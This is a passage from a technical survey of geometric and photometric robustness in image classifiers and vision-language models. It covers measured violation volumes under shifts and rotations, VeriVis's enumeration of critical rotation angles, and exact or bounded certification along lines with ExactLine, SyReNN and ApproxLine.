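| ImageNet | ordinary | 75.96% | 63.39% | 31.42% |
| ImageNet | random transformations | 65.96% | 68.60% | 32.90% |
| ImageNet | worst of ten | 76.14% | 73.19% | 52.76% |

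On CIFAR-10, training with random transformations cut the average violation volume from 39.1% to 9.1%. Worst-of-ten training lowered it only slightly further, to 7.7%, but raised grid accuracy by another ten points. Once the average is close to the error rate on unchanged images, it can't fall much further, but worst-case accuracy can still improve a lot. On MNIST, random transformations alone raised grid accuracy from 26% to 96%, which left almost no room for worst-of-ten training to improve it.

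On ImageNet, training with random transformations raised average accuracy at random settings by five points, barely changed grid accuracy, and lowered accuracy on unchanged photographs by ten points. For shifts alone, accuracy at the worst grid point fell from 60.42% to 45.72%. The network was more accurate on randomly transformed photographs than on unchanged ones, perhaps because its training included almost no unchanged ones. Worst-of-ten training avoided the loss on unchanged photographs and improved accuracy in every column.

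A second remedy, voting, leaves the network unchanged. The program makes several random copies of the incoming image, rotated by up to 15 degrees and shifted by up to 5% of its size, and outputs the most common label. This should work when the network errs at fewer than half of the nearby settings, and the results fit this. For the CIFAR-10 network with ordinary training, voting raised grid accuracy only from about 3% to 8% and cut accuracy on unchanged images from 93% to 80%. The best network from worst-of-ten training, which used slightly wider ranges, improved from 71% to 82% on the grid and also became more accurate on unchanged images. On ImageNet, the best combination of both remedies reached 56% on the grid.

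### Borders and pixel attacks

Rotating and shifting an image pushes some of it out of the frame, so a network might fail only because the object is no longer visible. To test this, Engstrom and colleagues put the images on a larger black canvas, so that nothing got cut off, and trained new networks on them. The CIFAR-10 network's accuracy on the grid rose only slightly, from 2.80% to 6.55%. The ImageNet network's accuracy fell from 31.42% to 15.38% on the grid and from 63% to 47% at random settings. Lost content therefore cannot be the main cause of the failures.

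They also filled the empty corners with a mirror image of the border instead of black. For the CIFAR-10 network with ordinary training, this raised accuracy at random settings from 60.76% to 66.42% but lowered grid accuracy from 8.08% to 5.37%. Mirror filling was therefore easier on average but harder in the worst case. However, the main results give 2.80% instead of 8.08% for what seems to be the same network and grid, with no explanation, so differences of a few points at such low accuracies deserve little weight.

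The filling rule matters more for networks trained with augmentation. A network trained on rotations with black corners had a grid accuracy of 60% when tested with black corners and 41% with mirrored ones. A network trained with mirrored corners had 41% with black corners and 54% with mirrored ones. Alternating between the two rules during training gave 57% and 53%, close to the better figure in each case. Networks evidently learn from augmentation, in part, to ignore the particular kind of corner they were trained on.

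Training against pixel attacks gave little or no protection against rotations and shifts. On MNIST, it lowered accuracy at the worst shift from 90% to 34%, while accuracy at the worst rotation stayed at about 71 or 72%. With rotations and shifts combined, grid accuracy fell from 26% to 1.2%. On CIFAR-10, grid accuracy rose from 2.8% to 6.0%, but accuracy on unchanged images fell by 12 points. When Engstrom and colleagues let an attacker rotate, shift and alter individual pixels at once, the total loss in accuracy was roughly the sum of the losses from the two kinds of attack. One would expect this if the two kinds of robustness are largely separate, as they are for the linear classifiers with equal and alternating weights.

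### One-pixel shifts in large pretrained networks

The CIFAR-10 and ImageNet networks in these experiments date from 2017, and training on much more data was an obvious possible fix. Shifman and Weiss (2024), in *Lost in Translation*, tested this with shifts that imitate a tiny turn of the camera. They cut a 224 × 224 window out of a 256 × 256 photograph and moved it so that one column of pixels left on one side and a new column from the photograph entered on the other. This requires no interpolation or filling in of missing pixels. They used 1,000 ImageNet photographs in which the object stays inside every window.

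They report both the average of $1-V$, which they call *consistency*, and one minus the vulnerable share, which they call *adversarial robustness*. Converted back, their results for class labels are:

| Network | Shifts up to 1 pixel: average $V$ | Vulnerable share | Shifts up to 9 pixels: average $V$ | Vulnerable share |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-50 | 5.5% | 13.6% | 8.4% | 30.2% |
| OpenCLIP | 5.6% | 14.6% | 9.5% | 34.8% |
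| DINOv2 | 2.4% | 6.6% | 4.1% | 15.8% |
| AFC | 1.0% | 2.7% | 3.4% | 12.3% |

ResNet-50 is the conventional baseline. OpenCLIP was trained on two billion pairs of images and captions, and DINOv2 on a very large collection of images without labels. AFC is a smaller network designed so that its output does not change under *cyclic* shifts, in which pixels pushed off one edge of the image reappear at the opposite edge. OpenCLIP is no more stable than ResNet-50, so a huge training set does not guarantee stability. DINOv2 is more stable, but a one-pixel shift still changes its label for one photograph in fifteen. AFC is the most stable of the four, although it was designed for a different kind of shift from the one tested here.

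Dividing the average violation volume by the vulnerable share gives the average $V$ among the vulnerable images. For all four networks, this average is between 35% and 41% for one-pixel shifts and between 26% and 28% for shifts of up to nine pixels. A vulnerable image thus tends to change its label at many of the allowed shifts, probably because the original is already close to a decision boundary.

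Shifman and Weiss also used each network's internal representation to find the picture most similar to a given image among 1,300 others of the same class, and counted how often a shift changed which picture was most similar. A one-pixel shift did so for about 40% of images in leading models, which is the best-known number from this work. This test is much more sensitive than counting label changes, because many of the 1,300 pictures may be almost equally similar.

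Their own remedy is to choose a smaller window inside the image by a fixed rule, so that the program usually picks the same piece of the scene before and after a shift. For a window of $k$ pixels in an image of $n$ pixels and shifts of up to $\Delta$ pixels, they prove that the share of cases in which an attacker can change the output is at most

$$1-\left(\frac{n-k+1-2\Delta}{n-k+1+2\Delta}\right)^2,$$

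provided that the rule is equally likely to pick any position. With $n=256$, $k=150$ and $\Delta=1$, this is about 7%, whatever network follows. Applied to DINOv2, the method cut the vulnerable share for one-pixel shifts from 6.6% to about 1.3%, and accuracy fell from 84% to between 82% and 83%.

Others have changed the network itself. Many networks cut the image into patches or keep only some of the values that a layer computes, so moving a pattern by less than the spacing can change the values passed to the next layer. This effect is called *aliasing*. In *Alias-Free ViT*, Michaeli and Soudry (2025) filtered it out of a vision transformer, which processes an image as a sequence of patches. The original network had 82.0% accuracy on ImageNet, kept the same label under 91.4% of random cyclic shifts, and had 70.9% accuracy at the worst of 169 shifts of up to six pixels. The new one scored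 81.8%, 99.5% and 81.3%, so even the worst shift barely reduced its accuracy, but training took 487 hours instead of 69. It was also the most robust of the networks they compared on realistic camera shifts, but its scores there were not near-perfect.

Michaeli and Soudry also tested a rival design that guarantees the same output for every cyclic shift by a whole number of pixels. Its violation volume on a whole-pixel grid is therefore exactly zero, but half-pixel shifts changed its label 6% of the time. A network can score perfectly on a grid just because the grid's spacing matches the shifts the network was designed to handle.

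A network that is stable under shifts can still be sensitive to rotation. *Parameter-Efficient Architectural Modifications for Translation-Invariant CNNs* (2026) describes a change that makes networks much more stable under shifts but does not significantly help with rotation or scaling. In *What DINO saw* (2026), DINOv2's score for outlining objects in photographs fell from 0.762 to 0.760 when the image was shifted cyclically, and to 0.456 when it was rotated by 90 degrees.

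### Vision-language models

A vision-language model takes an image and a question and answers in words. If the possible answers are fixed in advance, $V$ applies as before, with "a different answer" in place of "a different class". *Questioning the Stability of Visual Question Answering* (Rosenfeld, Glazer and Fetaya, 2025) and *Same Answer, Different Representations* (Wani, Suglia and colleagues, 2026) measured both the average and the vulnerable share. Both used cyclic sideways shifts of 4 to 16 pixels and rotations of exactly 30 degrees in either direction. The first three rows below come from Rosenfeld and colleagues and the rest from Wani and colleagues, who used a different set of questions.

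| Model | Shifts: average $V$ | Vulnerable share | Rotations: average $V$ | Vulnerable share |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 8% | 19% | 8% | 15% |
| Gemini 2.0 Flash | 7% | 17% | 8% | 16% |
| Qwen2.5-VL-7B | 6% | 17% | 8% | 17% |
| Qwen3-VL-2B | 6.2% | 16.8% | 12.2% | 16.6% |
| Gemma-3-4B | 9.7% | 22.9% | 17.3% | 23.4% |
| Gemma-3-12B | 14.5% | 35.5% | 25.9% | 34.1% |

The table shows that models with more parameters or higher accuracy are not always more stable. Gemma-3-12B answered 53% of the unchanged questions correctly and the smaller Gemma-3-4B 47%, but the larger model changed its answers about 50% more often. The table does not show how the strongest systems of late 2026 behave, because GPT-4o and Gemini 2.0 Flash are commercial models that their makers have since replaced, and the others are fairly small open models.

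For Qwen3-VL-2B, shifts and rotations have nearly the same vulnerable share, although the average is twice as high for rotations. This is because each image got eight shifts but only two rotations, and every extra setting is another chance to find a failure. A vulnerable share is therefore hard to interpret without the number of settings tested. The two rotations are also the ends of the range that Engstrom and colleagues used, so the rotation averages describe 30-degree turns, not random angles between -30 and 30 degrees.

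Measuring only accuracy would have missed most of this instability. Across 27,944 shifted images, Qwen3-VL-2B went from a right answer to a wrong one 694 times and from a wrong answer to a right one 618 times. Its accuracy therefore fell by only 0.3 percentage points, while 6.2% of its answers changed. Under rotation, accuracy fell by 1.8 points and 12.2% of the answers changed. $V$ and $E$ measure quite different things for a model that is right only 62% of the time to begin with.

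Some changes of answer are correct, because a large enough rotation can change the truth, for example when the question is whether a squirrel is climbing up. Rosenfeld and colleagues had another AI model sort the questions by whether their answers depend on orientation, then rotated the images in steps of 30 degrees through the full circle. Answers to orientation-dependent questions changed much more often, but a considerable number of the others changed too. Small shifts are a cleaner test because they seldom affect the right answer. In one example, moving a picture of butterflies by two pixels changed Qwen2.5-VL-7B's answer about whether there were two of them, and its stated probability varied widely rather than staying near one half.

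Lighting appears to matter less. In a side experiment with Qwen3-VL-2B on 100 images, Wani and colleagues found that brightness and contrast changes altered at most 1.8% of the answers, compared with 8% for blurring. The sample is too small to be conclusive, and a wider range of brightness would presumably alter more answers.

In *Semantic Richness or Geometric Reasoning?*, Qiu, Meurer and colleagues (2026) ran a related test on newer models. They showed each model two images and asked whether rotating the first could produce the second. With photographs turned by 90, 180 or 270 degrees, GPT-5.2 was right 99.5% of the time and Gemini 2.5 Pro 92.7%. With handwritten characters from 50 scripts, turned by 10 to 90 degrees, they scored 75.6% and 76.9%, where guessing would give 50%. The test measures whether a model recognises a rotation rather than whether its answer stays the same when an image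 is rotated, so these scores cannot be converted into a violation volume. They do suggest that results on photographs may not hold for sketches, symbols or diagrams.

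## Counting every distinct image a transformation can produce

A grid can miss violations that lie between its points. Pixels sit at whole-number positions and usually store whole-number values from 0 to 255, so after rounding, many neighbouring settings produce exactly the same image. VeriVis, a program by Pei and colleagues, closes the grid's gaps by listing every distinct image in a parameter range and running the network on each one. If the output never changes, the network has worst-case robustness for that image and range. VeriVis needs only the network's outputs, so it also works on commercial services that keep their networks secret.

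The whole numbers from -255 to 255 cover every brightness change, because adding 7.2 to every pixel value and rounding gives the same image as adding 7. For contrast, a pixel of value $n$ reaches the value $m$ when the factor is $m/n$, which gives at most 256 × 256 factors. Shifts reduce to whole numbers of pixels. Rotations are harder to list because the pixels don't all move to new positions at the same rotation angle.

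### The critical angles of a rotation

Pei and colleagues define the *critical parameter values* as a list of settings such that any setting between two neighbours on the list gives the same image as one of them. To find the list for rotation, VeriVis follows each pixel along its circle around the centre of the image. The pixel's rounded position jumps when the circle crosses a line halfway between two rows or two columns. If a pixel starts at $(i,j)$ and crosses such a line at $(i',j')$, the critical angle is

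$$c=\arccos\frac{ii'+jj'}{\sqrt{i^2+j^2}\,\sqrt{i'^2+j'^2}}.$$

The paper prints $ij+i'j'$ in the numerator, which must be a mistake. VeriVis then merges the angles for all the pixels, sorts them and keeps those inside the allowed range.

The paper's example is a 3 × 3 picture with its centre at (0, 0). The pixel at (1, 0) moves along a circle of radius 1 and meets the first halfway line at $(\sqrt3/2,\,1/2)$. The corrected formula gives 30 degrees for this point, while the printed one would give 64. Up to 30 degrees the pixel's position rounds to (1, 0), then to (1, 1), and from 60 degrees to (0, 1). The corner pixels are farther out and jump at 24.3 and 65.7 degrees. A quarter turn therefore produces only five different pictures:

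| Angles | Width of the interval | Picture |
|---|---|---|
| 0° to 24.3° | 24.3° | the original |
| 24.3° to 30° | 5.7° | each corner shows a copy of a pixel next to it |
| 30° to 60° | 30° | all eight outer pixels have moved one place around the centre |
| 60° to 65.7° | 5.7° | the four side pixels have made a quarter turn, but the corners still show copies |
| 65.7° to 90° | 24.3° | an exact quarter turn |

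Pei and colleagues show that, for an image with $n$ pixels, the number of distinct images a transformation can produce grows at most in proportion to $n$ for shifts, $n^2$ for rotation and scaling, and $n^3$ for shear, which slants the image. For brightness and contrast changes, the number does not depend on $n$.

The limit for rotation is higher than necessary. In *Incremental and Transitive Discrete Rotations*, Nouvel and Rémila studied the same critical angles, which they call "hinge angles". Three whole numbers determine each one: the two coordinates of the pixel and the halfway line it crosses. If no pixel is more than $m$ pixels from the centre, each number has fewer than about $2m$ possible values, so there are fewer than about $8m^3$ critical angles, which is proportional to $n^{1.5}$ instead of $n^2$. Amir, Butman and colleagues had already proved upper and lower bounds on the number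 of distinct rotated patterns in *Two-dimensional pattern matching with rotations*.

VeriVis's counts fit the lower rate. For rotations of up to 2 degrees either way, its table lists at most 8,370 critical angles for a 100 × 100 image and 95,496 for a 224 × 224 image. That is an increase by a factor of 11.4, close to the 11.2 expected if the count grows with the cube of the image's width. Growth in proportion to $n^2$, where $n$ is the number of pixels, would have multiplied the count by 25.

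The paper's introduction gives 95,496 distinct rotations for 299 × 299 images, but its table gives 225,552 for that size. The growth rate and the running times both support the table. VeriVis took 714.5 seconds per image to test rotations on VGG-19, which uses 224 × 224 images. If that required 95,496 runs of the network, each took about 7.5 milliseconds, the same as in the test of 250,000 shears. The difference matters for Inception-v3, which uses 299 × 299 images. Its average of 45,643 violations is 20% of 225,552 but 48% of 95,496.

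### A share of images is not a share of angles

VeriVis reports how many distinct images change the network's output. Dividing this count by the total number of distinct images gives a share of images, whereas the violation volume under a uniform distribution is a share of angles. Suppose a network fails on the second and fourth pictures in the table above, where copies have replaced the original corners. These are 40% of the five pictures but cover only 11.4 of the 90 degrees, or 13%. If the network fails only on the middle picture, the share of pictures is 20% and the share of angles is 33%.

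The remedy is to weight each image by the width of its interval. If the interval from $\theta_i$ to $\theta_{i+1}$ produces the image $x_i$, the violation volume for a range of total width $L$ is

$$V(x)=\frac1L\sum_{i:\;f(x_i)\neq f(x)}(\theta_{i+1}-\theta_i).$$

This value is exact because the network has run on every image in the range. If a transformation has two settings, the formula uses areas instead of widths. Pei and colleagues published only the counts, although VeriVis computes all the critical angles that the formula needs.

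The difference persists in larger images because the intervals remain very uneven, even though their average width is only about 0.00004 degrees. In a 224 × 224 image, the outermost row is about 112 pixels from the centre, so no pixel moves by half a pixel until the angle reaches $0.5/112$ radians, or about 0.26 degrees. The unchanged image therefore takes up 13% of the range from -2 to 2 degrees, yet it counts as one image among some 95,000. By a rough calculation, a quarter of the critical angles lie between 0.26 and 0.5 degrees in either direction, which is only 12% of the range.

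For brightness and shifts, the critical values are evenly spaced, so the share of images is practically the violation volume. For contrast, the paper's maximum of 32,512 factors between 0.5 and 2 matches the number of fractions $m/n$ in that range before removing duplicates, and the running times suggest that VeriVis tested them all. If so, it tested a factor of exactly 1 up to 255 times, as 1/1, 2/2 and so on. Only about 20,000 of the factors are distinct, so the counts for contrast don't convert reliably into shares of the range.

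### Violations in fifteen vision systems

Pei and colleagues tested ten networks that were current in 2017. Six were ImageNet classifiers, and four predicted a steering angle from a car's front camera. They also tested commercial image-recognition services from Google, Clarifai, IBM, Microsoft and Amazon. Their twelve transformations were changes in contrast and brightness, rotation, shear, scaling, shifts, mirroring, four kinds of local filtering such as blurring, and a patch covering part of the picture. They counted a violation when a classifier's top label changed at all or a driving network's output changed by more than 0.1.

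They averaged the number of violations over ten images for each transformation. The following shares come from dividing these averages by the maximum number of distinct images for each network's input size:

| Network | Brightness, -100 to 100 | Rotation, -2° to 2° | Shifts, -10 to 10 pixels |
|---|---|---|---|
| VGG-16 | 20% | 9% | 14% |
| VGG-19 | 21% | 27% | 12% |
| MobileNet | 12% | 12% | 15% |
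| Xception | 11% | 5% | 49% |
| Inception-v3 | 20% | 20% | 10% |
| ResNet-50 | 22% | 10% | 5% |
| Rambo (driving) | 45% | 7% | 6% |
| Dave-orig (driving) | 18% | 14% | 27% |
| Dave-norminit (driving) | 40% | 21% | 11% |
| Dave-dropout (driving) | 28% | 4% | 31% |

VGG-16, for example, averaged 39.4 violations among 200 brightness values and 8,782.8 among at most 95,496 rotations. The rotation column gives shares of images, not angles. None of the shares in the table is close to 0 or 1, so a modest sample could estimate any of them.

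The averages are too uncertain to rank the networks because each covers only ten images. A single photograph that fails at every setting adds ten percentage points to the average. This could explain much of the gap between Xception's 49% for shifts and Inception-v3's 10%.

The share of violations can be tiny even when a transformation has only two settings. For horizontal and vertical shears of up to 0.01, MobileNet had an average of 10.1 violations among at most 250,000 distinct images, or 0.004%. A random sample of a thousand images would probably include no violations. For the same shears, VGG-19's share was about 25%.

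In the commercial services, between 13% (Clarifai) and 50% (Microsoft) of the brightness values caused violations. These services return several tags for one picture, and more than one can be right, so a new top tag need not be a mistake. For example, Pei and colleagues show a photograph that Google's service tagged "spider", "arachnid" and "invertebrate". The same caution applies to similar ImageNet classes. When Pei and colleagues accepted either of the network's original top two labels, the number of violations fell sharply, because many violations had only moved the second choice to first place.

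According to the paper's abstract, VeriVis verified about 31.7% of test images, meaning it found no violations for them. This figure is the average of four results for MobileNet on 100,000 ImageNet photographs. The transformations were mirror images and three filters, each with no more than four settings. Depending on the transformation, 28.5% to 34.6% of the photographs had no violations, so around two thirds were vulnerable even with so few settings. MobileNet classifies 70.7% of the unchanged photographs correctly, so each of the four transformations must change the label of at least half of those.

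### Comparison with gradient search

Pei and colleagues also used a gradient method to search for brightness violations on MobileNet and Dave-orig. VeriVis found up to 64.8 times as many. Gradient search is therefore a poor way to measure the number of violations, but the comparison favors VeriVis because gradient search is designed to find one violation per image, which is all an attacker needs, rather than count them all. The ratio also does not show how many vulnerable images the gradient search missed. With only 200 brightness values, there is little reason not to test them all.

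They also looked for patterns in the violating settings. Blurring usually changes the output once it passes a threshold. For one photograph, MobileNet's output changed whenever the blurring window was more than 6 pixels wide. They found no obvious pattern for brightness and most other transformations, so they argue that testing only a sample of settings may give biased conclusions. This is a good argument against using a sample to rule out violations, but not against using one to estimate their share.

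### Wider ranges and combined transformations

The number of violations is hard to interpret without the range of transformations tested. When Pei and colleagues widened the rotation range for Dave-orig from 2 to 3 degrees either way, the average number of violations rose from 1,360.5 to 3,573.1. They attribute the increase to the larger number of critical values. But the number of distinct images grows only about 1.5 times, while the violations grew 2.6 times, so the share of violating images must also have risen, from about 16% to about 28%. If both tests used the same ten source images, roughly half of the rotated images between 2 and 3 degrees were violations.

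VeriVis tests combined transformations by trying every combination of their separate critical values. On MobileNet, combinations of blurring, brightness and shifts had more violations than the product of the separate counts, and Pei and colleagues conclude that combining transformations creates new failures. Exceeding the product isn't enough to show this, because the product counts only the combinations in which every part would fail alone. Suppose that 20 of 200 brightness values and 3 of 9 blurring windows change the output, and that a combination fails whenever either part would fail alone. Then 720 of the 1,800 combinations fail, compared with a product of 60, although neither transformation makes the other more harmful.

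Engstrom and colleagues' results for CIFAR-10 are better evidence, because the error rate for shifts and rotations together is 39.1%, higher than the 33% expected if the errors were independent.

Combining transformations also makes a full count impractical. On a laptop with one graphics card, VeriVis took 5 seconds per photograph for brightness on VGG-19 and about half an hour for shear. Combining 200 brightness values, 95,496 rotations and 400 shifts would produce 7.6 billion images from one photograph, which would take nearly two years to process at the same speed.

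The counts can also guide retraining. Pei and colleagues retrained VGG-16 on violating images made by blurring, shifting or changing the brightness of other photographs. The number of violations on ten test photographs then fell by up to 60.2%. Using several networks together is less promising, because they found that a large fraction of the images that fooled one network also fooled others.

### What rounding to the nearest pixel assumes

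The list of critical angles is complete only if each new pixel copies the value of the nearest old one. Under this rule, thin lines become jagged, and some pixels disappear while others appear twice, as in the second and fourth pictures of the 3 × 3 example. A shift of 0.4 pixels leaves the image unchanged. The jagged edges may affect a network's output, as may the blur from bilinear interpolation.

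Under bilinear interpolation, a pixel's value changes gradually between the critical angles. If the program rounds each value to a whole number from 0 to 255, the number of distinct images is still finite but far larger. Suppose neighbouring pixels in a 224 × 224 colour photograph differ by ten levels on average. Rotating the photograph from -2 to 2 degrees would then produce very roughly ten million distinct images, and testing them all on VGG-19 at VeriVis's speed would take most of a day. The critical angles would also depend on the pixel values, so VeriVis could no longer use one list for all images of the same size.

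Without rounding, almost every angle gives a new image. *Verification of Geometric Robustness of Neural Networks via Piecewise Linear Approximation* (Batten, Zheng and colleagues, 2024) contrasts VeriVis's finite list with continuous ranges, which cannot be tested exhaustively. It computes sound bounds on the pixel values instead. The share of distinct images that flip the output then has no meaning, but the angles that flip it still have a total length.

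## Exact lengths along a line of brightness, contrast or generated images

Without rounding, the images produced by varying the brightness over a range lie on a straight line in pixel space. Many networks behave simply enough along a straight line that a program can compute the violating length exactly.

Before clipping, brightness turns the image $x$ into $x+b\mathbf 1$, where $\mathbf 1$ is an image with the value 1 at every pixel. Equal steps in $b$ move the image by equal amounts in the same direction. Contrast turns $x$ into $cx$, which lies on the line from the all-black image through $x$. Clipping bends these lines, because a pixel stops changing once it reaches 0 or 1. However, ReLUs can do the clipping:

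$$\min(1,\max(0,v))=1-\mathrm{ReLU}\big(1-\mathrm{ReLU}(v)\big).$$

Clipping can therefore count as two extra layers at the front of the network, and the input is a straight line again.

### Splitting the line at every neuron

Each neuron in the first layer of a ReLU network receives a weighted sum of the pixel values plus a constant. Along a straight line this sum changes at a constant rate, so it crosses zero at most once. Since a ReLU is linear on either side of zero, the layer is linear between crossings. Later layers add more crossings, but only finitely many.

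ExactLine, the algorithm with which Sotoudeh and Thakur counted the linear pieces between an image and its attacked version, finds all the crossings one layer at a time:

1. Compute every neuron's input at both ends of the line. If it is $q$ at the start and $r$ at the end, with opposite signs, the crossing lies at the fraction $-q/(r-q)$ of the way along. Split the line there.
2. Apply the layer to the endpoints of each piece. The layer is linear on the piece, so a point a third of the way along is still a third of the way along afterwards.
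3. Treat each piece as a new line and repeat both steps for the next layer.

After the last layer, each class score is linear on every piece of the line, so two classes tie at most once per piece unless their scores coincide. Splitting the pieces at these ties gives intervals that each have a single top class. The intervals where the top class has changed make up the violating region, so their endpoints determine the violation volume for any reference distribution.

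A network with two hidden neurons is small enough to do by hand. Suppose an image has two pixels, $x_1=0.3$ and $x_2=0.6$, and $b$ runs from -0.2 to 0.2, so nothing needs clipping. The neurons receive

$$z_1=x_1+x_2-0.7,\qquad z_2=2x_2-x_1-1,$$

and the network outputs "day" if the score $s=\mathrm{ReLU}(z_1)-8\,\mathrm{ReLU}(z_2)-0.04$ is positive and "night" otherwise. The first neuron's input rises from -0.2 to 0.6, so it crosses zero a quarter of the way along. The second neuron's input rises from -0.3 to 0.1 and crosses zero three quarters of the way along. That gives three pieces with these endpoints:

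| $b$ | $z_1$ | $z_2$ | Score $s$ |
|---|---|---|---|
| -0.2 | -0.2 | -0.3 | -0.04 |
| -0.1 | 0 | -0.2 | -0.04 |
| 0.1 | 0.4 | 0 | 0.36 |
| 0.2 | 0.6 | 0.1 | -0.24 |

The score is constant on the first piece. On the second it rises through zero at $b=-0.08$, and on the third it falls through zero at $b=0.16$. The original image has a score of 0.16, so its output is "day". The output differs from "day" when $b$ is between -0.2 and -0.08 or between 0.16 and 0.2. These intervals have a total length of 0.16 out of 0.4, so the violation volume is exactly 40%. A grid of five evenly spaced settings would have given 60%.

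Real networks produce many more pieces. Sotoudeh and Thakur ran ExactLine from an all-black image to photographs from CIFAR-10, which amounts to changing the contrast factor from 0 to 1. Leaving out some outliers, three convolutional networks averaged 2,583, 3,579 and 14,065 pieces per line. A hundred such lines took 21 seconds for the smallest network and about ten minutes for the largest. They were measuring how much each pixel contributes to the output, so they did not publish violation volumes, but the same pieces would be enough to compute them.

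The number of pieces can grow as fast as $d^{\,l}$ for $l$ layers of $d$ neurons, but in practice most neurons never change sign along the line, and ExactLine often finishes within seconds on networks with more than 60,000 neurons. ExactLine requires a piecewise-linear network, so it does not apply to vision transformers such as DINOv2, which multiply and exponentiate values inside their layers.

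### Brightness and contrast together

When brightness and contrast both vary, the images $cx+b\mathbf 1$ fill part of a plane. *SyReNN* (Sotoudeh and Thakur, 2021) extends the algorithm to this case. The program starts with a polygon of settings, stored as a list of corners. If a neuron's input is positive at some corners and negative at others, the program adds corners at the two points on the polygon's boundary where the input is zero, then cuts the polygon along the line between them. It repeats this for every neuron in every layer. The scores are linear on each final polygon, so cutting along the lines where two classes tie gives the exact violating area.

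If the contrast factor in the two-neuron example also varies, from 0.9 to 1.1, the range becomes a rectangle. The neurons cut it into three polygons, and the violation volume rises from 40% to about 42.5%.

Sotoudeh and Thakur tested SyReNN on a network that advises aircraft how to avoid collisions. They varied the other aircraft's position in two dimensions, and SyReNN divided this plane into about 31,000 to 39,000 polygons in 10 to 13 seconds. DeepPoly, which computes sound but loose bounds, took over two minutes with the plane split into 10,000 cells, and its boundaries between the advisories were still imprecise. In an earlier test on a network of this kind, ExactLine found a stretch of "strong left" advice that evenly spaced samples had missed inside a "weak left" region.

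Sotoudeh and Thakur also tried more than two dimensions, but keeping track of all the faces of the resulting solids took too much work. SyReNN uses ordinary rounded computer arithmetic, so the corners it computes may be slightly misplaced. Sotoudeh and Thakur suggest checking the results with higher-precision arithmetic where this matters.

### Why rotation needs a different line

ExactLine also works for horizontal shifts. Between two whole-pixel shifts, bilinear interpolation blends the two shifted images in proportion to the distance, so shifts from -3 to 3 pixels form a chain of six straight segments. If the vertical shift varies too, the pixel values contain the product of the two shifts and are no longer linear.

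Rotation makes the path through pixel space curve everywhere, because the source points move along circles. The straight line in pixel space from an upright face to a tilted one is a cross-fade, and its midpoint shows two faint, overlapping faces, an image that no rotation produces. Balunović and colleagues enclose the true pixel values between linear functions of the angle, but the enclosure also contains images that no angle produces.

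Mirman, Gehr and Vechev (2020), in *Robustness Certification of Generative Models*, draw the straight line somewhere else. They use an *autoencoder*, a pair of networks trained to compress images and restore them. The encoder turns an image into a short list of numbers, here 32 or 64, and the decoder turns such a list back into an image. To turn a head, they encode a portrait and its mirror image, which gives two lists $e_1$ and $e_2$, and decode the points between them:

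$$T(x,\alpha)=D\big(e_1+\alpha(e_2-e_1)\big),\qquad 0\le\alpha\le 1,$$

where $D$ is the decoder. With a good autoencoder, the decoded faces seem to turn gradually from one side to the other. The single setting $\alpha$ replaces the angle. Because the decoder is itself a ReLU network, the decoder and the classifier together form one longer ReLU network with a straight line as its input.

### Weighted segments and boxes

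ExactLine would work on this combined network if memory were unlimited, but a decoder has to bend a straight line into a sequence of faces, and better decoders tend to produce more segments. ApproxLine, the program by Mirman and colleagues, therefore gives up some exactness. Each segment carries a weight equal to its share of the original line, and when the program splits a segment, it divides the weight in proportion to length. Before certain layers, it replaces groups of short neighbouring segments with a box that contains them all and carries the sum of their weights. A box needs only a lower and an upper limit for each neuron, so the program records how much of the line ended up in the box but not where in the box the images lie.

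Their worked example follows a chain of four segments, with weights 0.2, 0.2, 0.2 and 0.4, through a classifier with two inputs. The first ReLU layer cuts two of the segments in half, making six. The program puts the first five, which are short and close together, into one box with weight 0.6 and keeps the last segment, with weight 0.4. After the final layer, the first class has the higher score everywhere in the box, but the second class wins by 3 to 2.75 at a point on the remaining segment. The box alone therefore proves that the classifier chooses the first class with a probability of at least 0.6. The original image lies in the box, so its violation volume is at most 0.4.

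Counting only whole segments is unnecessarily cautious, since the program can also split the last segment at the tie. If $e$ is the total weight of the segment parts that keep the original class, the probability $P$ of that class satisfies

$$e+\sum_{\text{boxes entirely inside}}\lambda_j\;\le\;P\;\le\;e+\sum_{\text{boxes at least partly inside}}\lambda_j,$$

where $\lambda_j$ is the weight of box $j$ and "inside" means inside the region of that class. The bounds differ only by the weight of the boxes that straddle the decision boundary, so even a very coarse box costs nothing if it lies well away from the boundary. Subtracting both bounds from 1 gives sound bounds on the violation volume.

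### Bounds for generated faces

Mirman and colleagues tested ApproxLine on 64 × 64 portraits from CelebA, a collection of celebrity photographs with 40 labelled attributes such as "bald" and "young". The decoder had 74,128 neurons, and the attribute detector had 24,676. For 100 pairs of photographs, each pair showing one person with the same attributes in both, they computed lower and upper bounds on the share of the line between the two encodings where the detected attributes stayed the same. The bounds were less than 0.002 apart on average and took under 30 seconds to compute.

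The exact method often ran out of graphics memory. A faster method that encloses the images in one convex shape proved nothing, because any convex shape that contains two face images also contains their cross-fade. Random sampling often hit the 60-second time limit, but it had to produce an interval no wider than 0.002 at 99.99% confidence, which takes about 3.8 million samples for a share near one half. An interval ten times as wide would need only about 38,000, so the comparison favours ApproxLine mainly when a share must be known to a fraction of a percentage point.

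For one portrait and its mirror image, ApproxLine proved that at least 32 of the 40 attributes stayed correct along the whole line. In another test, Mirman and colleagues moved a face in the direction that adds a mustache and proved that 30 attributes never changed. The detector's "no beard" output stayed the same on between 83.522% and 83.528% of the line, so its violation volume is about 16.5%. These changes need not be errors, because the mustache direction probably adds some beard as well.

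Mirman, Hägele and colleagues (2021), in *Robustness Certification with Generative Models*, published a later version of the method under the name GenProve.

### Whether the generated images are the right ones

The bounds are sound for the images the decoder makes, which may differ from what a camera would record if the person turned their head. Even at $\alpha=0$, the classifier receives a reconstruction rather than the original photograph. If a detected attribute changes along the line, the decoder may have altered the face, or the detector may have made an error. The uniform distribution over $\alpha$ is also not uniform over angles. If a decoder covers the middle third of a turn within a tenth of the line, that third gets only a tenth of the weight.

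Yuan, Wang and Su (2023), in *Precise and Generalized Robustness Certification for Neural Networks*, object that a line between an image and a copy rotated by 30 degrees may pass through an image rotated by 90 degrees, and that a face may change apparent gender as it turns. Their method, GCert, looks for directions in the generator's coordinates that each change one property, such as the eyes or the hair colour. It also retrains the generator with an extra term that makes its images change smoothly. This term penalises the difference between an intermediate image and a blend of the two end images, although the printed formula has a minus sign where a blend needs a plus. A cross-fade would incur no penalty, so keeping the intermediate images realistic depends on the rest of the training.

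To test the result, Yuan and colleagues generated pairs of digits up to 30 degrees apart and measured the tilt of images between them. All the sampled images stayed within the right range. This is good evidence for digits, but it does not prove that the line contains every intended rotation and nothing else.

They then used GenProve with their generator to test a network that decides whether two portraits show the same person. Their bounds for 100 pairs, converted to violation volumes, are:

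| Change to one portrait | Violation volume |
|---|---|
| Direction of the face | 0 to 2.4% |
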